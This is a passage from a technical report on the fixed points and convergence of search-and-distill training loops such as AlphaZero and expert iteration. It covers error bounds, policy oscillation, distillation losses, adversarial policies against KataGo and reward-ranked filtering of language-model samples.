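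max over moves a of [ R(s, a) − γ V(s′) ]

where R is the reward for the move and the minus sign appears because V always takes the view of the player to move, who in s′ is the opponent. The random moves affect which positions the network trains on. They do not lower the targets, because each target assumes the best move, whatever the player actually did.

Combining bootstrapping, a neural network, and learning about one policy from another's games can make values diverge, which is why the combination is called the "deadly triad". AlphaZero avoids it by using actual game results as the value target rather than bootstrapping.

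Boige and colleagues chose games that existing solvers play perfectly, mainly Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, so they could measure errors against the optimal values. They gave value iteration and AlphaZero the same number of training examples and network updates, and trained AlphaZero with budgets from 32 to 512 simulations per move. Value iteration had a lower value error than every version of AlphaZero in both games, and none of its 20 runs per game diverged.

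Value iteration's lower error is partly due to what each network was learning to predict. The test measured both networks against optimal values, which are value iteration's target, while AlphaZero's network was learning to predict the results of games between imperfect players that explored. Most of the test positions also came from random play, and a program that moves at random 30% of the time probably trains on more such positions. The lower error therefore doesn't show that AlphaZero's network learned its own target badly.

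Quality of play is a fairer comparison, and value iteration also did well on it. Value iteration looked one move ahead, which took at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex. It played against AlphaZero, which used 512 simulations per move. On a scale from −1 (losing every game) to +1 (winning every game), value iteration scored −0.09 in Connect Four and +0.38 in Hex.

In another experiment, Boige and colleagues isolated the evaluator by keeping AlphaZero's policy network and search but replacing its values with those from value iteration. The hybrid made fewer mistakes than AlphaZero against a perfect opponent at every simulation budget in both games. They repeated the test on Othello and 9×9 Go with the published MiniZero programs, which use AlphaZero's method. With 200 simulations per move, the new values again made the programs stronger, though the hybrids need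 more compute because they evaluate two networks.

However, value iteration without a tree search lost to MiniZero in these two larger games. It evaluates every legal move once and cannot concentrate on promising ones. Boige and colleagues conclude that search may matter more for choosing moves than for learning values. They did not test chess or full-sized Go.

They also hypothesize about why training was stable. The maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, and in a single-agent problem, backups pass this bias from state to state without changing its sign. In a two-player game, an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the other one move earlier, so errors may partly cancel. For example, if each backup adds a bias b and γ = 0.9, the accumulated bias settles at b/(1 − 0.9) = 10b in the single-agent case but at b/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.53b in the game. Nobody has yet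 tested this explanation, and it gives no reason to expect the same stability in single-agent tasks.

### Christiano's reading: a fixed point instead of a reward

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano contrasts reinforcement learners, which optimize a reward function, with AlphaGo Zero, which converges towards a fixed point of a policy-improvement operator. He was interested in AI alignment. It is hard to write a reward function that captures what people care about, so he hoped to find an operator that makes a policy more capable while keeping it aligned. Repeating the loop would then produce a policy that is both capable and aligned.

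AlphaGo Zero moves toward a fixed point of an operator that includes the reward, which enters through the game results that train the value network and through simulations that reach the end of a game. By the proof above, an exact fixed point of such a loop maximizes the true return, so seeking a fixed point and maximizing return lead to the same policies. If one reversed the scoring so that the usual loser won, but kept the same search and initial network, the loop's fixed points would be players that are as good as possible at losing ordinary Go.

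Christiano allows for this in his account. He defines the operator as tree search plus playing the game out to see who wins, and he says using tree search to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. A commenter on the post adds that someone eventually wins the game, which keeps the move predictions from drifting away from reality. Someone agrees in a reply that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this sense, and more likely to be stable, than Christiano's general proposal.

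The contrast does hold for operators that don't use outcomes. Suppose each round samples 101 answers to a question from a model, then trains the model to give the most common one. Any model that always gives the same answer is a fixed point, whether the answer is right or wrong, and the loop will usually converge to the answer that was most common at the start.

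## What distillation does when the network cannot copy the search

So far we have assumed that the network copies the search exactly. A real network uses the same weights for every position, so fitting one search result can worsen the fit to another. Distillation therefore finds the nearest policy that the network can represent, a step called projection. The loop stops when search followed by projection returns the policy it started from. This condition is weaker than Huszár's, because search may still improve the policy there, but projection undoes the improvement every round.

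As before, worked numbers without a named source are this report's own.

### Improvement followed by projection

Ghosh and colleagues describe REINFORCE and its relatives as an improvement operator followed by a projection. Let μ be the current policy, with action values Q(s, a) and state values V(s), none of them negative. The improvement operator multiplies each action's probability by its value, which gives the target μ(a|s)Q(s, a)/V(s). The projection minimizes the KL divergence from this target to the new policy π, weighting each state by d(s)V(s), where d(s) is the discounted number of visits that μ makes to s. The factor V(s) cancels, so apart from a constant the loss is

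L(π) = −Σ_s d(s) Σ_a μ(a|s) Q(s, a) log π(a|s)

Ordinary REINFORCE takes one gradient step on this loss, and the operator version minimizes it fully before computing a new target.

At π = μ, the gradient of L is the negative of the gradient of the expected return J, so if one is zero, the other is too. If L also has no lower minimum elsewhere, as is true of a softmax over linear features, distillation leaves the policy unchanged at every stationary point of J. These fixed points include the best policy the network can represent, but also any poor local maxima.

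Ghosh and colleagues also prove that for any new policy π,

J(π) ≥ J(μ) + L(μ) − L(π)

The proof compares how likely each trajectory is under the two policies. The ratio x of these probabilities satisfies x ≥ 1 + log x, and multiplying by nonnegative rewards and summing gives the bound. So if the values are correct, even an incomplete projection raises the return, as long as it leaves the network closer to the target than μ was, by the weighted measure.

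The guarantee depends on matching the target to the projection. Raising the returns to a power above 1 makes the target greedier, and the best representable policy may then no longer be a fixed point. Ghosh and colleagues tested this in a four-room gridworld, where an agent must travel from the lower left corner to the upper right using the same four action probabilities in every state. Greedier targets with the KL projection learned faster at first but converged to a suboptimal policy. Switching to a divergence that suits the greedier target, or gradually returning to the ordinary target, restored convergence to the optimum. For targets that use the exponential of the return, Ghosh and colleagues know of no projection guaranteed to preserve the optimum.

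### A loss that ignores the stakes

AlphaZero's policy loss is

−Σ_s p(s) Σ_a π_search(a|s) log π(a|s)

where p(s) is the share of training examples that come from state s. The target probabilities sum to 1 in every state, so a position where the choice decides the game has no more weight than an equally common one where the choice hardly matters.

Suppose that a network has one probability of going left, which it must use in two states. In the first, which supplies 90% of the examples, left is better by 0.01. In the second, which supplies the other 10%, right is better by 1. The visit shares are fixed, the evaluator is exact, and the worse action earns 0 in both states. If the network goes left with probability p, its expected gain is

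0.9 × 0.01 × p + 0.1 × 1 × (1 − p) = 0.1 − 0.091p

so it should always go right and earn 0.1.

A search that puts all its probability on the better action gives the targets "left" in the first state and "right" in the second. The loss is then −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.9. The next search produces the same targets, so this is a fixed point. The network goes left 90% of the time and earns only 0.018, while following the search's choices would earn 0.109.

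This policy maximizes the average log probability of choosing the better action, a quantity that would not change if the stake in the second state rose from 1 to 1,000. It does not maximize the true return, which here equals the evaluator's score.

From the same starting point, Ghosh and colleagues' operators shift the policy from left to right. Each round multiplies the odds of going left by 0.09, the ratio of left's overall return (0.009) to right's (0.1). Over three rounds, the probability of going left falls from 90% to 45%, 7% and then 0.7%.

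AlphaZero's actual targets are softer than the greedy ones. With c = 1.25, the exact solution π̄ as the target, and the values left in these units, the loop converges as follows:

| Simulations | λ | Probability of left | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0% | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0% | 0.100 |
| 800 | 0.044 | 52% | 0.053 |
| 10,000 | 0.0125 | 79% | 0.028 |
| No limit | 0 | 90% | 0.018 |

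More search makes the final network worse here, starting at about 125 simulations. (The values are already exact, so extra simulations only make the target greedier. In practice they would also improve the values.)

When λ is much larger than the differences in value, the search target is approximately π(a)[1 + (q(a) − v)/λ], where v is the average value under π. The target then moves away from the current policy in proportion to the differences in value, and the slope of the cross-entropy loss is minus the slope of the return, divided by λ. As λ shrinks, the target in the high-stakes state puts all its probability on one action and can move no further, while the target in the low-stakes state keeps moving. Anthony and colleagues relied on a similar effect when they preferred visit distributions to single moves.

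Rescaling the values can remove this protection. If each search stretches its values so that the two actions span the whole range, both leads become 1, and the network ends up going left about 90% of the time even with 5 simulations.

The compromise also makes the policy more random than any of its targets. In 2019, Soemers and colleagues found that linear policies trained on visit distributions often had significantly higher entropy than the searches they were copying. Averaging over positions that the features cannot distinguish would produce this effect, though 200 games of training may also have been too few for a close fit.

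### Distilling values instead of choices

Weighting each state in proportion to its stakes does not fully solve the problem. With greedy targets, the weights in the example become 0.009 and 0.1. The network still goes left 8% of the time because the logarithm heavily penalizes giving any target action a low probability. A loss linear in the probabilities has no such penalty.

*Dual Policy Iteration*, by Sun and colleagues, uses a linear loss. *Dual Policy Iteration* treats the loop as an alternating optimization of the return gap between the expert and the network. The expert's update widens the gap, the network's update narrows it, and the only equilibrium has both playing optimally. Each round has two steps:

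1. Find the best expert within an average distance α of the current network policy.
2. Find the network policy with the highest average advantage over the expert, within an average distance β of the current policy.

The advantage of an action is its value minus the expert's average value, assuming in both cases that the expert makes all later decisions. This advantage is averaged over the states the current network visits when it acts by itself. AlphaGo Zero instead trains on positions from games the search played, and the network might never reach those positions by itself.

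Restated for returns instead of costs, the theorem guarantees an improvement per round of at least

Δ + G/(1 − γ) − βε/(1 − γ)²

Δ is how much better the expert performs than the current network, and it is zero without search. G is the new network's average advantage over the expert. The last term accounts for the change in which states the network visits, where ε is the largest average advantage or disadvantage in any state.

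However, the theorem treats G as nonnegative, which is guaranteed only if the network can represent the expert and β is large enough to let the network reach it. When the network cannot represent the expert, G may be negative and cancel part of Δ. In the shared-probability example, the expert earns 0.109, which is 0.091 more than the network that goes left 90% of the time. The network's best policy is to always go right, which earns 0.009 less than the expert, so the round still gains 0.082. The linear loss finds this policy immediately if β allows a change that large.

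*Dual Policy Iteration* also bounds how far the expert can be from optimal once Δ and G are both small. The bound explicitly assumes that a single network can take the best action in every state, and it requires starting states that cover the states an optimal policy would visit. The guarantee for step 2 doesn't carry over to the Hex program or AlphaGo Zero, because both distill with cross-entropy.

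The experiments include ten random decision problems with 1,000 states each. The learner was a linear classifier whose only input was the binary digits of the state's number, while its expert had a separate entry for every state. The method needed fewer samples than conservative policy iteration, which has a similar update. It also needed fewer samples than a standard policy-gradient method on simulated control tasks, although each iteration took longer. Neither baseline uses search, so these comparisons measure the benefit of search and provide little evidence about the choice of distillation loss.

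The 2019 objective of Soemers and colleagues, in which the network chooses one move and tree search chooses the rest, is also linear and would also select "always right". It differs from the network's own return when the network cannot handle some part of the game. Suppose the best line leads into positions that the network cannot distinguish from their features. A network that maximizes its own return learns to avoid that line, but under this objective it learns to enter it, because search will choose the later moves. Soemers and colleagues preferred that the network enter the line because they wanted to extract readable strategies from the policy, but this would be a poor choice for a network that has to play alone.

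Replacing the cross-entropy loss can make the network a stronger player on its own while weakening the search that trains it. Soemers and colleagues used both kinds of policy for the playouts in a tree search, and tested the resulting programs against a plain search in ten game settings. Policies trained with cross-entropy did at least as well as those trained with the replacement loss in all ten. The difference was clearest in Gomoku, where they won 28% of games compared with 18%, and in Knightthrough, where they won 76.5% compared with 63%.

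### How much each state counts

When the network cannot copy every target, the weights p(s) are part of the objective. If it could, they would affect only the speed of learning, as long as none were zero. The weights are often set accidentally, by how a program stores its data. *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2020) points out that the original Hex program kept one position from each game, while AlphaGo Zero kept them all. When every position is kept, a game of 80 moves counts four times as much as a game of 20.

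They tested three changes to the distribution of training data:

- One divides each position's weight by the length of its game, so that all games count equally.
- Another samples more often the positions where network and search disagree most, and partly corrects the loss for the extra sampling.
- The third trains a separate policy to steer self-play towards such disagreements.

They trained linear policies on fourteen board games, with 200 games of self-play per run, and ranked all the programs against each other. Programs trained with weighting by game length took 9 of the 28 top places (one for each side in each game), compared with 3 for ordinary expert iteration. Sampling by disagreement helped slightly early in training, and the steering policy on its own reduced the average win rate. Most of the average gains came early in training, and the effects varied widely between games. The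 runs were too short to show much about fixed points, and none of the three changes weights a position by the value at stake. People who train language models in such loops make the same choice when they set how much each prompt counts.

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) measured how uneven the weights become without correction. In AlphaZero's self-play games, the frequency of the n-th most common position is roughly proportional to 1/n^a, with a between 0.8 and 1.0. If a were 1 and there were 100,000 positions, the ten most common would supply 24% of the examples.

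In Connect Four, the value network's error rose steadily from common positions to rare ones. Difficulty cannot explain this, because the rare positions mostly come late in the game, and an exact solver evaluates them exponentially faster than the common ones. Larger networks had lower errors. The measurements cover only the value network, so they do not directly show that the policy is also more accurate in common positions.

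In Oware and Checkers, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Both games remove pieces from the board, so many different games end in the same few positions, which become some of the most common in the data. In Oware, larger networks predicted these late positions better than smaller networks did, but early positions worse. Search can easily handle an almost empty board, so accuracy matters least in the late positions, where the larger networks improved.

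Neumann and Gros suggest that the largest networks forget the openings. The largest Oware network's error on early positions fell at first and rose again late in training, while its error on late positions kept falling. Labels for early positions shift as play improves, whereas labels for late positions stay the same because their outcomes are nearly settled. But removing late positions from the training data did not fix the problem, so their frequency alone does not fully explain it.

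### Nim, where a partial fit is worthless

In the examples so far, a network that copies the search imperfectly still learns something useful. In Nim, which Zhou and Riis (2022) studied in *Impartial Games*, it may learn almost nothing. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, the player to move loses against perfect play exactly when every column has an even number of ones.

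In Nim, whether a count is odd or even (its parity) depends on every heap, so if one heap is hidden, you may be unable to tell from the others who is winning. A network that has learned only part of the answer may therefore do no better than chance, which leaves gradient descent no partial success to improve on. In chess or Go, seeing most of the board usually gives a good indication of who is winning.

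Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards of increasing size. It mastered small boards but played well only on those with fewer than 10 heaps, although they had expected it to handle 50 or more. On large boards, the policy network gave the search no useful guidance and the value network's predictions were no better than chance, and adjusting the training settings barely helped.

The loop can stall there because, under the search formula, the search returns the policy it received when all actions tie. This happens when the value network gives every position the same score and the search does not reach the end of the game, and distillation then has nothing to correct. Near the end of the game, the search does find correct values, but these spread back to earlier positions only if the network can generalize from them. Self-play makes this harder because imperfect players produce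 wrong results, and in earlier work Zhou and Riis found that even a modest share of wrong labels can reduce parity learning to guessing.

Zhou and Riis's term for the obstacle, "representational bottleneck", is only partly accurate, since they also cite networks with hand-set weights that compute parity perfectly. For a fixed board size, the network may be able to represent the right policy while training fails to find it. The loop gets stuck either way, but a larger network would be a natural remedy only if the current one could not represent the policy.

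They also distinguish a champion, which wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in every legal position. On a board with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, the first player wins by taking both counters from the heap of two, and every move after that is forced. Since the starting position occurs in every training game, a program can easily memorize this opening and become a champion. To be an expert on the same board, it must compute the parity of up to 100 heaps. A loop can therefore maximize the return from the starting position while its network remains wrong in most of the positions it could face.

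Search can sometimes correct a policy network's error. Zhou and Riis gave Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, a chess position built to imitate a small game of Nim. The program's policy network gave a 50% probability to a losing pawn move and 21% to the winning one, but its value network rated the winning move correctly, and the search found it after examining only a few positions. In another position, the program missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after searching more than a million positions. Both positions were chosen for their difficulty, so they show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

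## Checking whether the loop settles: error bounds, cycles and games

The proof that a loop ends at an optimal policy when its evaluator learns from real outcomes assumed exact values and an exact search, which real loops don't have. Error bounds limit the return lost to the resulting errors, but they also hold for loops whose policy never stops changing, so they don't show that a loop settles. They also depend on the evaluator's largest error in any state, even one that training rarely visits.

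Calculations without a named source are again this report's own.

### The classical error bound

Let ε be the evaluator's largest error, in any state, about the current policy's value. Let δ be the most by which the chosen action falls short of the best h-step plan, judged by the evaluator's own scores. Efroni and colleagues prove that, in the limit of many rounds, the policy loses at most this much true return compared with an optimal policy:

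(2γ^h ε + δ) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ^h)]

With h = 1 it becomes the classical bound for approximate policy iteration, (2γε + δ)/(1 − γ)². The factors have these origins:

- The 2 is there because the evaluator can overrate the action that the search picks and also underrate the one it passes over.
- The γ^h discounts the evaluator's error, since the search uses its scores only at the end of an h-step plan.
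- The first division, by 1 − γ, allows for the same loss at every step of an episode, since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).
- The second division, by 1 − γ^h, allows for errors from earlier rounds. Each round can retain up to γ^h of the previous shortfall and then add a new one.

The h-step form covers loops that train the evaluator on the tree's values or on complete outcomes, but not the scheme that adds a few real rewards to old scores. That scheme's error factor, γ^m + γ^h, can exceed 1.

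With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, the bound for one-step search is 0.0198/0.0001 = 198. For 50-step search, γ^50 is about 0.605 and the bound drops to 3.06. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, so even the worst policy loses no more than 100 and the one-step bound rules out nothing. The 50-step bound limits the loss to about 3% of the range.

But δ = 0 is hard to achieve with a 50-step search. Even with two actions per state, there are more than 10^15 plans of that length. A search that samples a few of them will sometimes miss the best one, and a δ of 0.01 adds another 2.5 to the bound. However deep the search, δ contributes at least δ/(1 − γ).

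In his 2022 lecture slides, Bertsekas notes that the classical error bound is multiplied by 1 − γ if the policies converge, which turns 198 into 1.98. To see why, suppose the loop has settled on policy π with evaluator v. Because v is within ε of v_π everywhere, T v_π exceeds Tv by at most γε. Tv exceeds T_π v by at most δ, and T_π v exceeds v_π by at most γε. So one step of optimal lookahead improves on v_π by at most 2γε + δ, and summing this improvement over all steps, with discounting, gives a bound of (2γε + δ)/(1 − γ). The classical bound divides by 1 − γ a second time because errors from earlier policies can carry over, which no longer happens once the loop has settled.

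### Why the bounds are loose

All these bounds assume that errors fall in the worst places with the worst signs. Bertsekas calls them overly conservative when the evaluator is already close to the optimal values. In a finite problem, a policy that is greedy for an evaluator close enough to those values is exactly optimal, but the bounds still allow a loss.

The two-state example from the start (γ = 0.9, optimal values 36 and 40) shows how far the bound can exceed the true loss. Under the optimal values, moving out of A is worth 36 and staying is worth 33.4. An error of e in each state can shift this comparison by at most 1.8e, so the greedy policy is optimal as long as both errors are below 1.44. If both errors are 1.4, the true loss is zero, but the bound is 25.2, which is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the evaluator's largest distance from the optimal values.

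Finding ε is also a problem. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation*, repeat Rémi Munos's observation that most practical algorithms give no way to bound the error over all states. Training keeps the average error low in the states the policy visits, but the error in other states can still be arbitrarily large.

### A loop that never stops switching

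A bound on the eventual loss describes a region around the optimum. The policy can wander about in that region forever. Young and Sutton give an example small enough to check by hand, in which the only real choice is at the start:

- Going left from A leads to B and then D. Leaving B earns −1 and leaving D earns 1.
- Going right from A leads to C and then E. Leaving C earns −1 and leaving E earns 3.

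The first move gives no reward and there is no discounting, so left is worth 0 and right is worth 2. The evaluator is too small to score every state separately, so B and E must share one score, and C and D another. After each round, the loop fits the evaluator to the current policy's outcomes, weighting states by how often that policy visits them.

| State | True value | Score if the policy goes left | Score if the policy goes right |
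|---|---|---|---|
| B (left path) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D (left path) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C (right path) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| E (right path) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

While the policy goes left, C scores 1 and B scores 0, so one-step search switches to the right. While it goes right, B scores 3 and C scores 2, so search switches back. The loop alternates indefinitely between the best policy and the worst one. This is an example of the circulation that Huszár warned about.

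The evaluator's training error doesn't reveal any of this. It is exactly zero in every round, because the current policy never visits the states that the evaluator has wrong. The policies themselves do reveal it, and anyone who compares the networks from successive rounds will see the switching. (In a loop with longer cycles, two successive networks may look much alike, so it is worth comparing networks many rounds apart as well.)

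Deeper search changes the loop's behaviour but does not reliably fix it. A two-step search scores the left path as −1 plus D's score and the right path as −1 plus E's score. These totals are 0 and −1 under the policy that goes left, and 1 and 2 under the policy that goes right, so the loop keeps whichever policy it starts with. In a second example by Young and Sutton, the left path earns 1 and then −1, and the right path earns 3 and then −1. There, one-step search has two stable policies and two-step search oscillates. In both examples, a three-step search reaches the end of the episode and finds the right answer from real rewards.

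Bertsekas (2011), in *Approximate policy iteration*, compares oscillation between poor policies to gradient methods getting stuck in poor local optima. He suggests that oscillation may explain the weak results of approximate policy iteration on Tetris, and remarks that the field had shown little concern about it. He also argues that aggregation, one way of fitting values, does not cause oscillation. This is consistent with Young and Sutton's example, whose evaluator also pools states into groups, because Bertsekas fixes the weight of each state within its group in advance, whereas in the example the weight depends on the current policy.

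With fixed weights, the scores in the example don't depend on the choice at A, so the switching ends, but the loop may still settle on the wrong choice. If the two states in each group have equal weight and the evaluator trains on its own estimates of the next state, B's group scores 1.33 and C's group scores 0.67, so the loop settles on going left and earns 0.

### What smaller steps fix

Greedy search jumps all the way from one policy to the other. Suppose instead that the policy goes right with probability ρ. The fitted score is then 3ρ for B and 1 + ρ for C. These scores are equal at ρ = 0.5, so there is no reason to move the policy in either direction at that point.

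A proximal penalty lets the loop approach this point gradually. The exponential update with weight λ changes the log odds of going right by (1 − 2ρ)/λ each round. The table gives the probability of going right, starting from 90%:

| Round | Greedy | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.3% | 80% |
| 2 | 100% | 98.4% | 69% |
| 3 | 0% | 0.4% | 60% |
| 4 | 100% | 98.8% | 55% |
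| 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 53% |

Near 50%, each round multiplies the remaining deviation by 1 − 1/(2λ), so the loop settles there only if λ is above 0.25. AlphaZero's penalty has the same threshold because the two updates agree when differences in value are small. With two actions, c = 1.25 and values in these units, λ drops below 0.25 at 21 simulations, so a loop with that search budget or a larger one would keep swinging instead of settling.

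Wagner (2011), in *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration*, explains oscillation similarly, treating many greedy methods as a limiting case of policy-gradient methods that use a learned value function.

Young and Sutton give a general reason why gradual policies help. If the update is a continuous function of the policy, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one fixed point exists. The loop may still fail to reach it, as the λ = 0.1 column shows, and the fixed point may be poor. At ρ = 0.5 the policy earns 1, while always going right would earn 2.

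In their third and most troubling example, the left path now earns 1 and then −1, the right path earns −1 and then 3, and the same pairs of states share scores. B's score is 3ρ and C's is 3ρ − 1. Left therefore looks better by exactly 1 whatever the policy does, so the loop converges to the worse choice from any start, and smaller steps only slow it down. The best policy is representable, and the evaluator can score every state on its path correctly, but the loop still moves away from it.

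Young and Sutton checked that standard algorithms behave the same way, with 30 runs of each. On the first example, Q-learning oscillated, while two actor-critic methods, which change the policy gradually, settled on a random mixture. On the third example, all three converged to the inferior policy. They then gave each state its own input and trained a small neural network by deep Q-learning. With four hidden units, the network eventually did well on all three examples. With two, it oscillated on the first example. On the third, 7 of the 30 runs ended in oscillation and the rest usually settled on the inferior policy. But on the second, every run eventually found the better policy, which the theory does not predict.

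REINFORCE cannot cycle in this way if its steps shrink suitably, because it follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the true return. It also does not move away from the best representable policy, which is one of its fixed points. But its estimates are much noisier, which is the main reason to use a learned evaluator.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a large search-and-distill loop, because a big network is rarely forced to give two unrelated positions the same score, and a deep search relies less on any single score. Still, the examples show that low evaluation error on the current policy's own games does not, in general, guarantee convergence to a good policy.

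### Two players taking turns

In self-play, the opponent changes whenever the policy does. An exact loop still converges in a finite game where players take turns and see the full game state. Values become correct at the end of the game first, then at earlier positions. The fixed point is minimax play, in which each player makes the move that is best against the strongest reply.

The counting game that Ota and colleagues used, where players add 1 or 2 and the first to reach 7 wins, is short enough to follow. Assume one-step search and exact evaluation of every total:

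1. In round 1, search finds the winning moves from 5 and 6. Evaluating the new policy then shows that a player facing 4 loses.
2. In round 2, search learns to move to 4 from 2 and from 3. Evaluation shows that a player facing 1 loses.
3. In round 3, search finds the winning opening, which is to add 1.

KLENT's convergence proof works backwards in the same way, with an equilibrium softened by the entropy bonus in place of minimax play.

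The classical error bound is infinite in such games because γ = 1, but a direct argument gives a useful guarantee. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, draws are impossible, and the evaluator is within ε of the minimax value in every position. If ε is below 1, every score has the right sign, so a player who always moves to the position the evaluator rates worst for the opponent never turns a winning position into a losing one.

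That makes ε close to an all-or-nothing measure. A program that judges every position correctly except one lost position, which it scores as won, can have a tiny average error. But its ε is at least 1, the same as for a program that misjudges half the positions in the game. How much the one mistake matters depends on whether an opponent can steer the game towards that position.

### When both players move at once

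In rock-paper-scissors, every deterministic policy can be exploited. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors, so a loop that always trains towards the best reply to its current policy cycles forever. The only unexploitable policy plays each move with probability one third.

Smaller steps led to a fixed point in the previous one-player example, but they don't here. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and each round applies the exponential update against the current policy. The values of the three moves always sum to zero, and the policy's average value against itself is also zero. By Jensen's inequality, rescaling the new probabilities to sum to 1 can then only lower their average logarithm, so the policy moves further from the uniform one every round unless it started there.

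Near the uniform policy, with λ = 1, one full cycle takes 12 rounds and multiplies the distance from that policy by about 5.6. With λ = 10, a cycle takes about 109 rounds and increases the distance by about 20%, so the policy still spirals outwards, but more slowly.

With λ = 1 and an entropy bonus of weight τ, a policy that starts near the uniform one converges to it if τ is above about 0.15. The bonus does not shift the equilibrium in this symmetric game, but it would in most games.

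Averaging over rounds is the other standard remedy. In regret matching, each player keeps a running total, for every action, of how much better that action would have done than the strategy they played. This total is the action's regret, and the player chooses among actions with positive regret in proportion to it. The latest strategy may keep changing, but in a two-player zero-sum game, if each player's average regret is at most x, their *average* strategies form an approximate equilibrium in which neither can gain more than 2x by deviating. The choice between deploying the latest policy and the average therefore matters much more here than in Go.

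*Simultaneous AlphaZero* (Becker and Sunberg, 2025) builds a search-and-distill loop on this method for two-player zero-sum games with deterministic transitions, in which both players act simultaneously at every step. The search treats each position in its tree as a small matrix game and solves it approximately with regret matching, and a network learns values from the results. Modelling such a game as turn-based would give the second player the unrealistic advantage of seeing the first player's move.

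In the paper's 2026 revision, their main guarantee concerns the value network V_K after K rounds with search depth D:

‖V_K − V⋆‖ ≤ ρ^K ‖V_0 − V⋆‖ + [(1 − ρ^K)/(1 − ρ)] · (ε_search + ε_fit)

V⋆ is the equilibrium value, and the two errors come from approximate search and imperfect fitting. The norm is a p-th power average over a state distribution μ, and a larger p gives more weight to the largest errors. ρ equals γ^D · C, where C measures how strongly D steps of play can concentrate on states rare under μ. The bound requires ρ to be less than 1.

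It also requires the training states in every round to come from the same μ. The program that Becker and Sunberg recommend takes its states from self-play, so the state distribution shifts with the policy, and Becker and Sunberg offer no guarantee for that case. Young and Sutton's examples rely on the same kind of shift, but they don't prove that this program would fail.

Even with a fixed μ, the condition on ρ is severe. C is built from a sum over all sequences of D joint actions, and there are 9^D such sequences when each player has three actions, as in Becker and Sunberg's experiments. Each sequence contributes 1 on average, so C is at least 9^(D/p), and ρ can be below 1 only if γ is below 9^(−1/p). For p = 2, this means a discount factor below one third. At γ = 0.99, p would have to be at least 219, and the norm would then be almost the same as the largest error in any state. Becker and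 Sunberg also give a version for the largest error itself, with ρ = γ^D and no condition on μ, but that version again depends on an ε that nobody can measure.

Their experiments compare three searches with 50 tree queries per move, over 1,000 games for each pairing and side. One task is a pursuit game between two steered vehicles, and the other is a contest in which one satellite tries to keep another in view. In the pursuit game, an untrained search playing itself averages a score near zero, and adding the value network gave an advantage of 0.60 over that search. Reusing learned regrets as well gave a small further gain of about 0.05 head to head, but only when the regrets had a low weight, because higher weights made play worse.

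These results are against other versions of the same search, and each comes from a single trained model. They do not measure how much a dedicated opponent could win against the trained system.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

Go is a turn-based game with perfect information, so there is a deterministic player that always wins from a winning position, and an exact loop would find one. The open-source program KataGo is far stronger than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) showed that it is still a long way from that fixed point.

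Researchers trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo with an AlphaZero-style loop in which the search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary won more than 97% of its games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman, and still won most games when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move. The adversary plays Go badly, and amateurs can beat it.

It mainly works by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo rates the group as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

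Retraining has helped only partly. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses and trained new adversaries against each one:

| Defense | Win rate of a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-built positions of the known attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different network architecture, a vision transformer | 78% |

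Some of the defenses did stop the attacks that were already known. Most of the reliable new ones were further variations on the ring.

The most likely explanation is the same as in the switching example. Strong players seldom build such rings against each other, so the rings are rare in self-play, and misjudging them adds almost nothing to the average training error. Tree search does not correct this, because the decisive mistake comes many moves before the capture. At that point, nearly every line in the tree ends in a position that the same evaluator misjudges.

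Ratings from self-play and from matches against similar programs would not reveal the weakness either, since the positions that expose it rarely arise in those games. In the terms Zhou and Riis used for Nim, KataGo is a champion but not an expert.

The repeated success of ring attacks suggests that the network learns the particular rings it has seen, not the general rule for when a ring is safe. More adversarial games could in principle teach it that rule, but Tseng and colleagues' results don't show how many it would take. The failed defenses could also suggest a rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which every policy has some counter and retraining only changes which one, but Go's rules don't force such a cycle, because an unbeatable policy exists.

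## Loops that filter a language model's own samples

The simplest kind of search for a language model is to sample several answers to the same prompt and keep the good ones. The model trains on those, then samples again. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) study one such loop, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, and cite Anthony and colleagues' expert iteration as an early form of it. In the terms used so far, a prompt is a state, a whole answer is a single action, and the evaluator is whatever decides which answers to keep, such as a program that checks the final answer or a network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

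As before, derivations and worked numbers without a named source are this report's own.

### Keeping only correct answers

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and rejects everything else, and let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. If the model copies the accepted samples exactly, its new policy is

π′(a) = π(a)/p for correct answers, and 0 for all others

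This is the starting model conditioned on being correct. If the starting model gave its only two correct answers with probabilities 3% and 1%, the new model gives them with probabilities 75% and 25%. In the next round every sample passes the filter, so these probabilities don't change. The loop maximizes the success probability in one round and, as with the tied actions earlier, keeps the starting model's 3:1 ratio.

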